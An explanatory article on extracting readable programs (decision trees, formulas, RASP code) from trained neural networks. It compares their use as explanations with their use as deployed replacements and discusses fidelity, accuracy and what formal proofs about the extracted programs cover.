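# Explaining a neural network with an extracted program, or deploying the program in its place

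## The extracted program and its two uses

Program extraction means building a small, readable program that imitates a trained neural network, called the source network. The program can be a decision tree, a rule list, an automaton, a formula or a few lines of ordinary code. Some engineers extract a program to understand or check the network, which stays in service. Others run the program instead and switch the network off. In either case, they may go on to prove something about the program, because short programs are much easier to reason about than networks, but they can easily lose track of exactly what they have proved.

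### Why a network is hard to read

A trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a patient's test results, and returns other numbers, such as a score for each possible diagnosis. Layers of simple units compute the output from the input. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve or threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

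Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, works through a network small enough to read. It has five inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output unit, which gives 1 when

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0

and 0 otherwise. Three rules describe it exactly. The output is 1 if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1; if x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₅ is 0; or if x₁ and x₃ are 1 and x₅ is 0. There are only 32 possible inputs, so anyone can check by hand that the rules and the network agree on every one.

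This is harder with larger networks, for reasons Craven sets out. They have hundreds or thousands of weights (a modest number today). Hidden units, the ones between input and output, combine many inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. A feature that a person would recognise, such as "high blood pressure", usually corresponds to a pattern across many units, each of which is also part of other patterns.

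The same structure makes it hard to prove things about the network. A common kind of hidden unit outputs zero when its sum is negative and otherwise outputs the sum unchanged. A proof may have to treat these two cases separately for every unit, which gives up to 1,024 combinations for ten units and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

### Four small programs

A decision tree is a series of tests that leads to an answer. Craven's thesis includes one with seven tests, extracted from a network that diagnoses heart disease from 13 features of a patient. The first test checks whether the patient meets at least four of ten conditions, among them female sex, a normal exercise test and no chest pain on exertion. If so, the tree returns "okay". If not, it returns "disease" for patients with an abnormal exercise test and uses five more tests to classify the rest. One of the ten conditions, fasting blood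 sugar above 120 mg/dl, looks odd because it counts towards health. A physician would want to know whether the network also treats it that way, but could not tell from the tree alone.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network to add binary numbers. Such a network reads its input step by step and carries a vector of activations forward. When they plotted some 10,000 of these vectors, the points fell into four tight clusters, which encode two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. Treating each cluster as one state turns the network into an automaton, which has a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. This four-state automaton does column addition, and their method then turns its table into Python.

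Formulas suit networks trained on physical data. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) trained networks on the motion of interacting particles, then searched for a short formula that reproduced the part of each network that handles pairs of particles. They recovered the true force laws, including a spring force and a repulsion that falls off as 1/r².

Short code can look like this, from an illustration in Bjørner, Judson and colleagues, in *Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*:

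`if p(4,2) > p(4,3) or p(4,2) > p(4,4) then 7 else 1`

Here p(i,j) is the darkness of one pixel in a small image of a handwritten digit. This line reproduces a model's answers on three images. `if p(2,2) > p(2,3) then 7 else 1` also reproduces them, but it compares different pixels and must give different answers on some other images. Bjørner and colleagues say that their programs carry no guarantee beyond the sampled points. For a real network with 34,000 parameters, a program that matched it on 100 images needed 19 branching points and compared 23 pixels.

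Such examples make the method look somewhat better than it is. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, argues that in most practical cases some symbolic system can match a network as closely as one likes, but that the result may be no more readable than the network. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, show that readability trades off against agreement in an aircraft-taxiing system. Their diagrams show when to trust the system's learned perception, given the weather, the time of day and the starting position. The most readable diagram scored 0.95 for readability and 0.61 for agreement with the samples, another scored 0.71 and 0.94, and a compromise scored 0.89 and 0.90.

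### Keeping the network or removing it

In an invented example, a car's braking controller is a network that reads speed, wheel slip and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and outputs a brake command between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Engineers extract a decision tree from the network and prove that the tree commands full braking whenever the gap is shorter than the stopping distance. On a wet road at 60 km/h, with a gap shorter than the stopping distance, the tree outputs 1 and the network outputs 0.3.

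In explanatory use, the network still controls the car, and the engineers read the tree, test it and prove things about it to learn about the network. On the wet road the car brakes at 0.3 even though the proof is correct, because the proof applies only to the tree.

In replacement use, the engineers install the tree instead of the network. On the wet road the car brakes fully, as they proved the tree would. The proof still depends on assumptions about the sensors, the brakes and the formula for stopping distance, but not on any about the network. The engineers may lose whatever the network did better than the tree.

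The same extracted program can be used to explain a network or to replace it. In the software that Tan and colleagues released, one command replaces a block of the network with a formula and another restores the block. Recent work includes both uses. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a search for failures that uses a formula instead of the neural model it came from, although the two differ locally. In *From GNNs to Symbolic Surrogates via Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Delay Prediction* (2025), formulas replace a network's blocks one by one until none is left.

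### Fidelity, task performance and Zhou's distinction

Rule extraction began in the late 1980s, when Stephen Gallant wrote a routine to extract if-then rules from a simple network so that an expert system could explain its conclusions. By the early 1990s, other researchers were extracting automata from recurrent networks. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gave the field its standard criteria for judging the results: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency is whether extractions from different training runs classify the test examples alike. Researchers usually measured comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions.

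Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which program and network give the same output. Accuracy is one measure of task performance, that is, of how well a system does the job itself, whether or not it agrees with the network. If N(x) is the network's output on input x, P(x) the program's and h(x) the right answer, then

fidelity = Pr[P(x) = N(x)]  and  accuracy = Pr[P(x) = h(x)].

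TREPAN, the best-known extraction algorithm of the decade, was meant for the first use, explaining the network. Craven and Shavlik described it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN generates artificial inputs, runs the network on them and grows a decision tree from the outputs. It gives priority to expanding the tree at points that many inputs reach and where the tree often disagrees with the network. In the paper's experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each test and stopped at 15 tests. Since TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, it works with any architecture.

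On the heart data, the network was right for 84.5% of test patients and the extracted tree for 81.8%, with a fidelity of 94.1%. A tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the patient records was right for 71.0%. Extracting a tree from the network thus gave better accuracy than learning one from the data, which suggests that the extracted tree could be deployed in the network's place.

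From these figures we can also calculate how many of the network's errors the tree repeats. There are only two possible diagnoses, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The network misdiagnosed 15.5% of patients. Of all patients, the tree repeated the network's error on 13.9%, corrected it on 1.6%, and made new errors on 4.3%. On a second task, recognising the DNA sequences called promoters, fidelity was lower, at 85.7%. The network was right on 90.6% of cases and the tree on 87.6%. The tree corrected more than half of the network's errors but made new ones on nearly 9% of all cases.

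If the extracted tree corrects the heart network's misdiagnoses, it is a better replacement for the network but a worse explanation of it, because it no longer shows which patients the network misdiagnoses. Tan and colleagues found a stronger example in the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose solutions are chaotic. They trained a network on one trajectory and replaced its central block with formulas. The original network predicted the training trajectory best, but the version with formulas had a much lower average error over 200 other trajectories with random starting points. The researchers suggest that the network had learned piecemeal shortcuts that fitted a single trajectory. If so, the version with formulas predicts new trajectories better because it lacks those shortcuts, and for the same reason it reveals little about them.

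Zhi-Hua Zhou, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, had described this conflict in general terms in *Rule Extraction* (2004). Suppose the test set gains one more example, which the network gets wrong. If the rules match the network's answer, their accuracy drops, but if they give the correct answer, their fidelity drops. Rules with perfect fidelity can't be more accurate than the network, yet several researchers had extracted rules that were. Zhou concluded that the field had confused two aims, which the paper's subtitle distinguishes as "using neural networks or for neural networks?" Extraction *using* networks aims to produce an accurate and readable system, so Zhou argued that fidelity should not count in judging the result. Extraction *for* networks aims to find out how a network works, which makes fidelity essential and accuracy irrelevant.

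The first aim corresponds closely to replacement use and the second to explanatory use. Zhou's division is slightly too sharp for safety purposes. If a manufacturer road-tests a network for a million kilometres and then replaces it with a tree, it will want to know how much those tests show about the tree, which depends on how often the tree and the network agree.

### Proof, testing and the training distribution

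Both measures are averages over a distribution of inputs, usually the training distribution, from which the network's training examples came, so neither is a guarantee. A figure measured on ordinary cases gives little information about inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those cases. Rare cases within the distribution raise a similar problem. If one braking situation in 10,000 involves ice, a tree can have a fidelity of 99.99% and disagree with the network every time there is ice.

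Test data can also have the same blind spots as the training data. Odense retells a medical case in which a learned model predicted patients' survival to help a hospital decide whom to send home. The model predicted that patients with a particularly deadly combination of symptoms would survive, because earlier patients with those symptoms had gone straight to emergency care and most had survived as a result. More test records from the same hospital would have confirmed the prediction. People found the fault by inspecting the model's decisions.

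Unlike any number of tests, formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, called the verified domain. A property is a precise statement about behaviour that is either true or false. For example, one property of Craven's five-input network is that it outputs 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₅ is 0. Those three inputs and the constant contribute 6 + 4 − 0 − 9 = 1. The other two inputs, x₃ and x₄, add between 0 and 4 (the thesis mistakenly prints 6, but this does not affect the argument). The sum is therefore at least 1, so the output is 1.

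If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the property covers just four cases, and testing all four would also prove it. If x₃ and x₄ can take any value from 0 to 1, as a sensor reading might, there are infinitely many cases, but the same proof still works. The property fails without the condition on x₅. For example, when x₁, x₂ and x₅ are 1 and the rest are 0, the sum is −3. An input on which a property fails is called a counterexample.

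Early work on rule extraction used both ways of checking. In 1988, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano tested each candidate rule by running the network on two chosen inputs. As Craven points out, this procedure could accept rules that did not match the network's behavior. Gallant's later method passed whole ranges of values through the network, letting every input not in the rule vary freely, and accepted only rules that held for all those values.

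Gallant's check was a proof about the network. Engineers who extract a program today mostly prove things about the program, because it is small enough for the proof to succeed. With Craven's five inputs the difference does not matter, since the rules and the network agree on all 32 cases and whatever is true of one is true of the other. A controller that reads continuous measurements has too many possible inputs to compare case by case, and a fidelity of 94%, or even 99.99%, does not show that the program and the network agree on all of them. When a manufacturer presents a proof that the brakes will always engage in time, we therefore need to know whether it is about the system in the car or only the one the engineers analysed.

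## Extracting a program to explain the network or to replace it

Whether engineers want to explain a network or replace it determines which examples they collect, how they penalise disagreement and how large the extracted program may be.

### VIPER: extracting a controller to replace the network

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using a numerical reward. At each step the controller receives the state of the system, such as the position and speed of a ball, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. A straightforward way to copy a network's policy is to record the states it encounters and the actions it chooses, then fit a decision tree to them. But once the tree is in control, a small mistake can lead to a state unlike any in the recording. Because the tree wasn't trained on such states, it is likely to make another mistake,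 which takes the system even further from the recorded states.

DAGGER, an older algorithm, avoids this by running the tree itself and recording which action the network would have taken in each state that the tree reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended DAGGER to take account of how much each mistake costs. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses two quantities. V(s) is the total reward still to come if the network controls the system from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the controller takes action a now and the network controls everything after that. The extraction then goes as follows:

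1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it visits. In the first round the current policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add these pairs to the ones from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), which is the reward that the worst possible action would forfeit.
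4. Draw a new training set from the pairs, with probability proportional to weight, and fit a decision tree to it with a standard algorithm.
5. Go back to step 1. After the last round, keep the tree that did best in validation.

If every action in a state leads to about the same result, the state has a weight close to zero and rarely appears in the training set. States where one wrong action loses the game appear often.

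For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran VIPER for 80 rounds of ten games each. The resulting tree had 769 nodes and got the maximum score of 21. DAGGER, which counts all mistakes equally, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. The researchers think VIPER's trees are smaller because the algorithm concentrates on the critical states.

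"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" favors small trees mainly because they are easier to verify, and it proves properties of several. A program that replaces a network doesn't need to be readable, and the paper's tree for a simulated running robot has 9,757 nodes. That tree earned a reward of 4,014, against the network's 4,189. The Pong tree would also be an odd explanation of its network, because it takes the coordinates of the ball and paddle as inputs, while the network takes the screen image. The tree therefore gives no information about how the network finds the ball.

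VIPER does not correct the network's errors, because its labels are the network's actions, right or wrong. In practice the weights also usually come from the network's own estimates of future reward, so if those estimates don't reflect a danger, the tree gets few examples of it. When a network outputs only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability in place of Q.

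### High fidelity with no reward

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the policy with the higher fidelity performs much worse, to show why it matters how serious a mistake is. The example works for many sizes, and here the controller has T = 300 time steps. It starts at position 0 in a corridor that runs from −99 to 99. At position −98 it can go down to a goal worth 300. The right-hand end is worth slightly less, say 299.5, and the left-hand end is worth nothing. The run ends when the controller reaches the goal, goes past either end, or tries a move that is not available at its position.

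The network goes left 98 times and then down, which earns 300. Suppose the only available programs are "always go left" and "always go right".

| Policy | Moves in the run | Moves that differ from the network's | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 100 | 99 | 299.5 |

"Always left" differs from the network only at position −98, where it walks past the goal. "Always right" differs from the network everywhere except at the last position, where right is the only move available. The paper gives the rates of disagreement as 1/T and 1 − 1/T, or 1 in 300 and 299 in 300. Both runs end after 100 moves, so 1 in 100 and 99 in 100 are more accurate, but the conclusion is the same.

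The loss from a move is V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the action the policy takes. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, summed over a run, equal the reward the policy loses compared with the network. "Always left" makes one mistake, which loses 300. The first 98 mistakes of "always right" lose nothing, because even at position 98 the network could still turn round and reach the goal in 197 steps, with 202 left. The next move to the right removes that chance and loses 0.5.

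VIPER's weights are cruder than these losses in reward, because they are based on the worst possible action instead of the one the tree takes. In the corridor, the worst action is to try going down where there is no way down, which ends the run and forfeits all 300. Every position except the two ends therefore gets the same weight, and the weighting would not favour "always right". VIPER's theoretical guarantee does not cover decision trees, because it requires a kind of loss function that they do not have. The case for VIPER therefore rests on its experimental results, such as the small Pong trees.

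The example still shows that fidelity alone is a poor reason to deploy a program and not a very good measure of an explanation. "Always left" correctly describes 98 of the network's 99 moves but leaves out the one that earned the reward.

### Students that do well without matching their teacher

In ordinary classification, too, good task performance does not guarantee fidelity. In knowledge distillation, engineers train a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. Students often perform well, so people tend to assume that they are close copies. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how closely students match their teachers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* In one experiment, which involved sorting small photographs into 100 classes, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. The teacher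 classified 70.5% of the test images correctly, and the student gave the same answer as the teacher on only 77.2% of the test images.

With a larger architecture, the student was more accurate than its teacher. When Stanton and colleagues added artificial images to the student's training set, it agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. Agreement and accuracy conflict less when the teacher is much better than anything the student could learn alone. When the teacher combined several networks, students that copied it more closely tended to be more accurate. Even then, the best agreement with a five-network teacher was 86%, and the training recipes that gave the best accuracy did not give the best agreement.

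The main obstacle was training. Students disagreed with their teachers even on the images they had trained on. In one case, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and still only 83% after 5,000. When the researchers started the student from a blend of 37.5% teacher weights and the rest random, agreement reached nearly 100%, but with 25% teacher weights it did not. The student could have matched its teacher perfectly, but training did not find the weights to do so. This may not carry over to decision trees, which algorithms fit differently, but a small tree has a more basic problem, since there may be no tree of that size that matches the network.

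Fidelity figures also need a baseline, because two good classifiers agree on many cases simply by both being right. If one is right 75% of the time and another 95%, they must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with one that had learned from a different teacher, and often found that the unrelated student agreed with the first teacher nearly as well. The heart-disease tree from Craven's work does better against a rough baseline. It agreed with the network on 94.1% of patients, whereas the two would have agreed on about 72% if they had made their errors independently.

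Copying can still be a good way to get a replacement, especially when data are scarce. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained students on a tenth of the data for the same 100-class task. Students that learned from the teacher's outputs were right about 61% of the time, compared with about 35% for students that learned from the correct labels. With all the data, the advantage shrank to two percentage points. The gain was larger where students agreed more with their teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. Language models don't seem to follow this pattern. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance.

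Engineers can choose how far the student should follow the teacher, because the usual training objective has a setting for it:

loss = α × (error against the correct answers) + (1 − α) × (difference from the teacher).

If the program will replace the network, it makes sense to raise α wherever correct answers are available, so that they can override the network's mistakes. A program meant to explain the network should be fitted only to the network's answers, so α should be 0.

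### Decompiling a transformer to explain it

All these methods work from a network's outputs, so the programs they produce can compute the same answers in a different way than the network does. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from the weights instead. They translate small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, into a version of RASP, a programming language designed to mirror what transformers compute.

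A transformer represents each input token, such as a character or part of a word, as a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. A small network then processes each position separately. The RASP version has a matching operation for each step: `select` computes the weights, `aggregate` takes the average, `element_wise_op` processes single positions, and `project` converts the result into scores for the next token.

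Layer normalisation does not fit this scheme, because it divides each vector by a number that depends on the vector itself. If a fixed multiplier can replace that number, the step becomes linear. Huang and colleagues prove that some RASP program then has exactly the same outputs as the transformer, and their proof shows how to build it. Each vector is a sum of contributions from different sequences of heads, and the program keeps a separate variable for each sequence. It starts with two variables, one for tokens and one for positions. After a layer with four heads it has 11, and each further layer multiplies the number by about five. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, so the program grows exponentially with the depth of the network. For one transformer with four layers of four heads, the full translation has 16,201,616 lines.

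Since nobody can read such a program, the researchers prune it. They attach an adjustable gate to each part and train the gates to shut off as many parts as possible while changing the predictions as little as possible. They do this in stages so that they never have to write out the full program. They then try to replace the remaining learned matrices with simple ones from a library, such as "attend to positions that hold the same token". A decompilation counts as successful if the program matches all of the network's predictions on at least 90% of the test inputs, a threshold the researchers say they chose by common sense.

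The program with 16 million lines shrank to three lines, which count how often each character occurs in a string and output the most frequent one. The program extracted from another transformer, trained to generate properly nested brackets up to four deep, has four lines. This program allows an opening bracket while fewer than four are open, a closing bracket while at least one is open, and the end of the string when none are open.

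The full translation comes with a transfer argument, which shows that a property of the program also holds for the network. If layer normalisation is exactly linear, anything proved about the 16 million lines is also true of the transformer. Pruning breaks this argument, so the three lines are linked to the transformer only by agreement on at least 90% of sampled inputs. That figure also has the baseline problem, because a network that is nearly always right will agree with any correct program for the task, however the network works inside. The better evidence that the three lines describe this transformer is that the researchers obtained them by cutting down its weights.

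Decompilation mostly worked for transformers that had learned a general solution. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, they obtained transformers that stayed accurate on the longer inputs, and they could decompile these but not the transformers for the other three tasks. They also trained transformers on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Decompilation succeeded for nine of the 14 that stayed accurate on longer inputs and for none of the other three.

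The researchers attribute the failures to the networks, which probably rely on a tangle of shortcuts that no short program can express. This is plausible, but the method itself can also be at fault. It succeeded for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for 3, because a fixed multiplier could not replace layer normalisation in that transformer. A failed decompilation therefore does not prove that the network lacks a simple algorithm. The method also fails on the networks that break down on longer inputs, which is inconvenient for safety work because those networks most need explaining. The researchers did extract programs from some of them by requiring the program to match the network only on inputs of the training length, but such a program does not show what goes wrong on longer inputs.

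### Earlier work on recurrent networks

Michaud and colleagues, whose extracted adder appeared in the previous section, had extracted Python programs from network weights in 2024. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest recurrent network that can do a task, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour, and finally looks for discrete states. The simplification makes the extracted program much easier to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, the program extracted after simplification stores those numbers and adds them, while the one extracted without it uses five variables and constants such as 190 and −187.

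MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 small tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 by writing code from examples, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Some of MIPS's failures came from noise in the network, which left a few wrong entries in the extracted table of states. Others occurred because the network stored a continuous quantity, as it did when finding the most common number in a list, so there was no small set of states to extract.

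The researchers counted a program as a success if it did the task perfectly. They could also use this criterion for explanation because they had discarded every task on which the network made test errors, so a program that was correct on the test data also matched the network there. They also proved that the extracted adder is correct for all binary numbers, but their evidence for the network itself was still a perfect test score.

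### Replacing parts of a language model to test an explanation

Large language models make many errors and are far too big for a complete translation of this kind. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, explained single attention heads instead. They recorded which tokens a head attends to in a set of simple children's stories, gave a summary to another language model, and had it write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They scored each function by how much its predicted pattern overlapped with the actual one. Doing this for all 1,664 heads of four models cost about $150.

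Hayes and colleagues tested the functions as explanations by replacing the heads' own attention patterns with them in three of the running models, starting with the best matches. If the model behaves as before, the function has presumably captured what the head contributes. With 25% of the heads replaced, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by as little as 16% on average. The researchers measured this on the same kind of stories they had used to write the functions. On six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning, replacing 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce the scores.

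They conclude that the functions capture almost the whole role of up to 30–40% of heads, but their control experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. When they instead switched heads off in the same order, two of the models scored almost as well on the questions as they had with the functions, until about a third or half of the heads were off. Many of these heads contribute little, so the model's behaviour stays the same whether or not the function is a good explanation. On the stories, the functions did work better than switching heads off, at every level of replacement for two models and above about a quarter of the heads for TinyLlama.

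A good match may also be weak evidence of how a head works. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best-matching function was written for a different head. Each function also describes only where a head attends. The network still has to supply the information the head moves from there and do all the later processing, so nobody could run these programs without it.

### What to decide before extracting

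The table sets out the main choices for each use.

| Choice | To explain the network | To replace the network |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Match the network's outputs and, where possible, its internal steps | Do the task well, and penalise each disagreement by what it costs |
| Data | Inputs the network meets in service, plus any cases a reviewer asks about, all labelled with the network's own outputs | Situations the program itself gets into when it is in control, labelled with correct answers where they exist and otherwise with the network's outputs |
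| Allowed size | Small enough for a person to read, like the three-line program of Huang and colleagues | Small enough for the verification tool and the hardware, like the 769-node Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues |
| The network's errors | Reproduce them, because a program that corrects them misdescribes the network | Correct them where possible, because a program trained only to copy the network may repeat them |

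## Deploying the program: what its proof covers

When engineers replace a network with an extracted program, they need no transfer argument, because the program they analysed is the one that runs. In the earlier braking example, the tree's fidelity to the network doesn't affect the proof, because the proof doesn't involve the network. Fidelity still affects how well the car drives, since a tree that often disagrees with a good network will probably drive worse.

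### What the proof assumes

Removing the network does not remove every assumption. A proof about the braking tree applies to real cars only if all of these hold:

- The property captures what people want. A tree can command full braking at every short gap and also brake hard on an empty motorway, if nobody thought to forbid that.
- The model of the environment is accurate. To get from "the tree commands full braking" to "the car stops in time", engineers need equations for the tyres, the road and the brakes, and real cars may not obey them.
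- The car stays in the verified domain. A proof for speeds up to 130 km/h does not apply at 140.
- The time horizon is long enough. Some proofs cover only a fixed number of steps from the start, and the car may drive on for hours.
- The code in the car computes what the analysed program computes. Solvers often work with exact numbers while a chip rounds them, and a compiler can add errors of its own.
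- Any network left in place works. If a camera network estimates the gap and the tree uses the estimate, the proof covers only the tree's response. When the network reports 80 metres and the true gap is 20, the tree can drive on without violating anything the engineers proved.

### Proving that a controller never loses

Bastani and colleagues, who developed VIPER, could not prove that their Atari Pong tree always wins, because they had no equations for how the Atari game behaves. They wrote a simpler game instead. A ball bounces on a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle 8 units long moves along the bottom. The ball rebounds from the top, the sides and the paddle without losing speed. If it misses the paddle, the player loses. Five numbers describe the game at any moment: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (vₓ, v_y) and the paddle's position. At each step the controller moves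 the paddle left or right or leaves it still.

A network trained on this toy game survived for the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 test games. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree from the network, and the tree also played perfectly. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree never loses.

A game can go on forever, so they could not simply follow it to the end. They used induction. Suppose that whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen, it is certain to be there again at some later step. Then the player never loses, because a lost ball does not come back. The researchers assumed that the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step, so a trip down the screen and back up takes at most 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 steps. They therefore needed to examine only 40 steps, which they turned into a formula:

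1. Write s₀, s₁, …, s₄₀ for the state of the game at each step.
2. Divide the possible states into regions so that, within any one region, the tree always chooses the same action and the ball always moves or bounces in the same way. The next state is then a linear function of the current one, with a different function for each region.
3. Let φₜ be the statement that sₜ follows from sₜ₋₁ by the rule for its region, and let ψₜ be the statement that the ball is in the upper half at step t.
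4. The property is: if φ₁, …, φ₄₀ and ψ₀ are all true, then at least one of ψ₁, …, ψ₄₀ is true.

They gave the negation of this formula to Z3, a solver that determines whether any values satisfy a combination of equations and inequalities. If Z3 finds such values, the values describe a counterexample, a game in which the ball starts in the upper half and does not return. If Z3 proves that there are none, the property holds for every one of the infinitely many starting states.

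The formula itself can be written incorrectly. The paper prints φₜ with "or" between the rules for the different regions, where it needs "and". With "or", any state could follow any other, and Z3 could not have confirmed the property. Z3 did eventually confirm it, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed version.

Z3 found a counterexample on the first attempt. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The program had played perfectly in testing without revealing this fault, even though the ball comes down some six to twelve times in a game of 250 steps. The network did not have this fault, so extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network may have other faults that they had no way of finding.

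They repaired the system in two separate ways. In one, they used the counterexample to find a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. In the other, they left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either repair, Z3 proved that no counterexample remained, and every run took less than five seconds.

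The repaired tree never loses, in games of any length, as long as the game follows its equations and the ball keeps to the assumed speeds. The second repair changes the game rather than the controller, so its proof also requires that change to stay in place. Similarly, a proof that relied on fitting stronger brakes to a car would no longer apply if a garage put the old ones back. The first repair makes a better case for replacing the network with the program. Engineers can add one test to a tree and know exactly which states it affects, whereas retraining a network to fix one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere.

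### Shorter horizons and approximate physics

In the cart-pole problem, a standard control exercise, a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up, then extracted a decision tree from it. A tree with one test and two possible actions was enough to earn the maximum reward of 200, which means it kept the pole up for 200 steps.

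Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays within a set angle of upright, but this proof covers much less than the one for toy Pong. It applies only to runs that start with all four variables between −0.05 and 0.05, and only to the first ten steps, a twentieth of a test run. It also replaces the true, nonlinear equations of motion with linear ones, which are accurate while the pole is nearly upright. But the proof shows only that the pole stays nearly upright under the linear equations, and small errors at each step could in principle carry it past the limit under the true ones. The researchers suggest removing the ten-step limit with an inductive argument like the one for toy Pong, and replacing the single approximation with linear upper and lower bounds on the true motion.

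Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, repeated the proof with the same ten steps and the same linear equations for a slightly richer kind of program, in which a linear rule selects one of several small trees. One of their cart-pole programs reduces to a single line: push right if

2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω > −1

and left otherwise, where x and v are the cart's position and velocity and θ and ω the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every program they checked passed. Programs with two trees took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds to verify, and those with eight trees took up to 336 seconds, so even for a problem with four variables the size of the program matters.

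Their results also show that fidelity has little to do with the proof. Their best cart-pole programs chose the same action as the network more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for the best tree from VIPER, and both kinds earned the full reward of 200. Neither percentage is part of the proof, because Z3 receives a formula made up of the program and the equations of motion.

### When the network lacks the property

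Bastani and colleagues also wanted a stable cart-pole controller, meaning one that makes the system settle at the goal whenever it starts close enough to it. They trained a new network, without the instruction to move right, and extracted a tree from it. Both got the full reward of 200, but neither was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so a controller could earn all of it while the pole wobbled indefinitely. A more faithful tree would not have helped, since a perfect copy of an unstable network is also unstable.

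The researchers therefore abandoned the network and extracted a tree from an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a conventional controller that calculates its actions from the equations of motion. This controller is stable at least where those equations are close to linear. The new tree has three nodes, with a linear formula for the force at each of its two leaves, and it also earned 200.

To prove that it is stable, they looked for a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else nearby, and always decreasing as the system moves, much as a swinging pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. If such a function exists, the system has to settle at the goal. They analysed only the leaf that applies at the goal, which gave them a single linear formula. They then used an optimisation method to search for V and for the region in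 which it works. In 3.9 seconds, this proved stability for a region that includes every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. A brute-force search, the only method they knew of that could prove stability for a neural network, ran for more than ten minutes and covered a region 10⁻¹⁵ times the size.

This proof has no time limit, and its equations are more accurate than the linear ones, though still approximate. But its guaranteed box is smaller than the box of starting states in the ten-step proof. VIPER can turn a good controller into a form that is easy to verify, but if the controller lacks the property to be proved, engineers have to add it by hand, as with the paddle, or find a better controller to copy.

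### Robustness in Atari Pong

Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion for the real Atari game, so they could prove only properties of the controller on its own. They chose robustness. A controller is ε-robust at a state if it chooses the same action in every state that differs by at most ε in each variable. This is easy to calculate for a decision tree because each leaf covers a box of states, so a state's robustness is its distance to the nearest box with a different action.

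They computed the largest possible ε at five random states, which took just under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. The values ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Reluplex, then one of the leading tools for verifying networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, although they ran it at much lower precision (0.1 instead of 0.00001).

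The comparison supports the general claim that trees are easier to verify, but Reluplex did not analyse the network that the tree came from. That network takes the screen image as input, while the tree takes state variables (the paper says there are seven but lists eight). The researchers trained another network on the state variables so that Reluplex could handle it.

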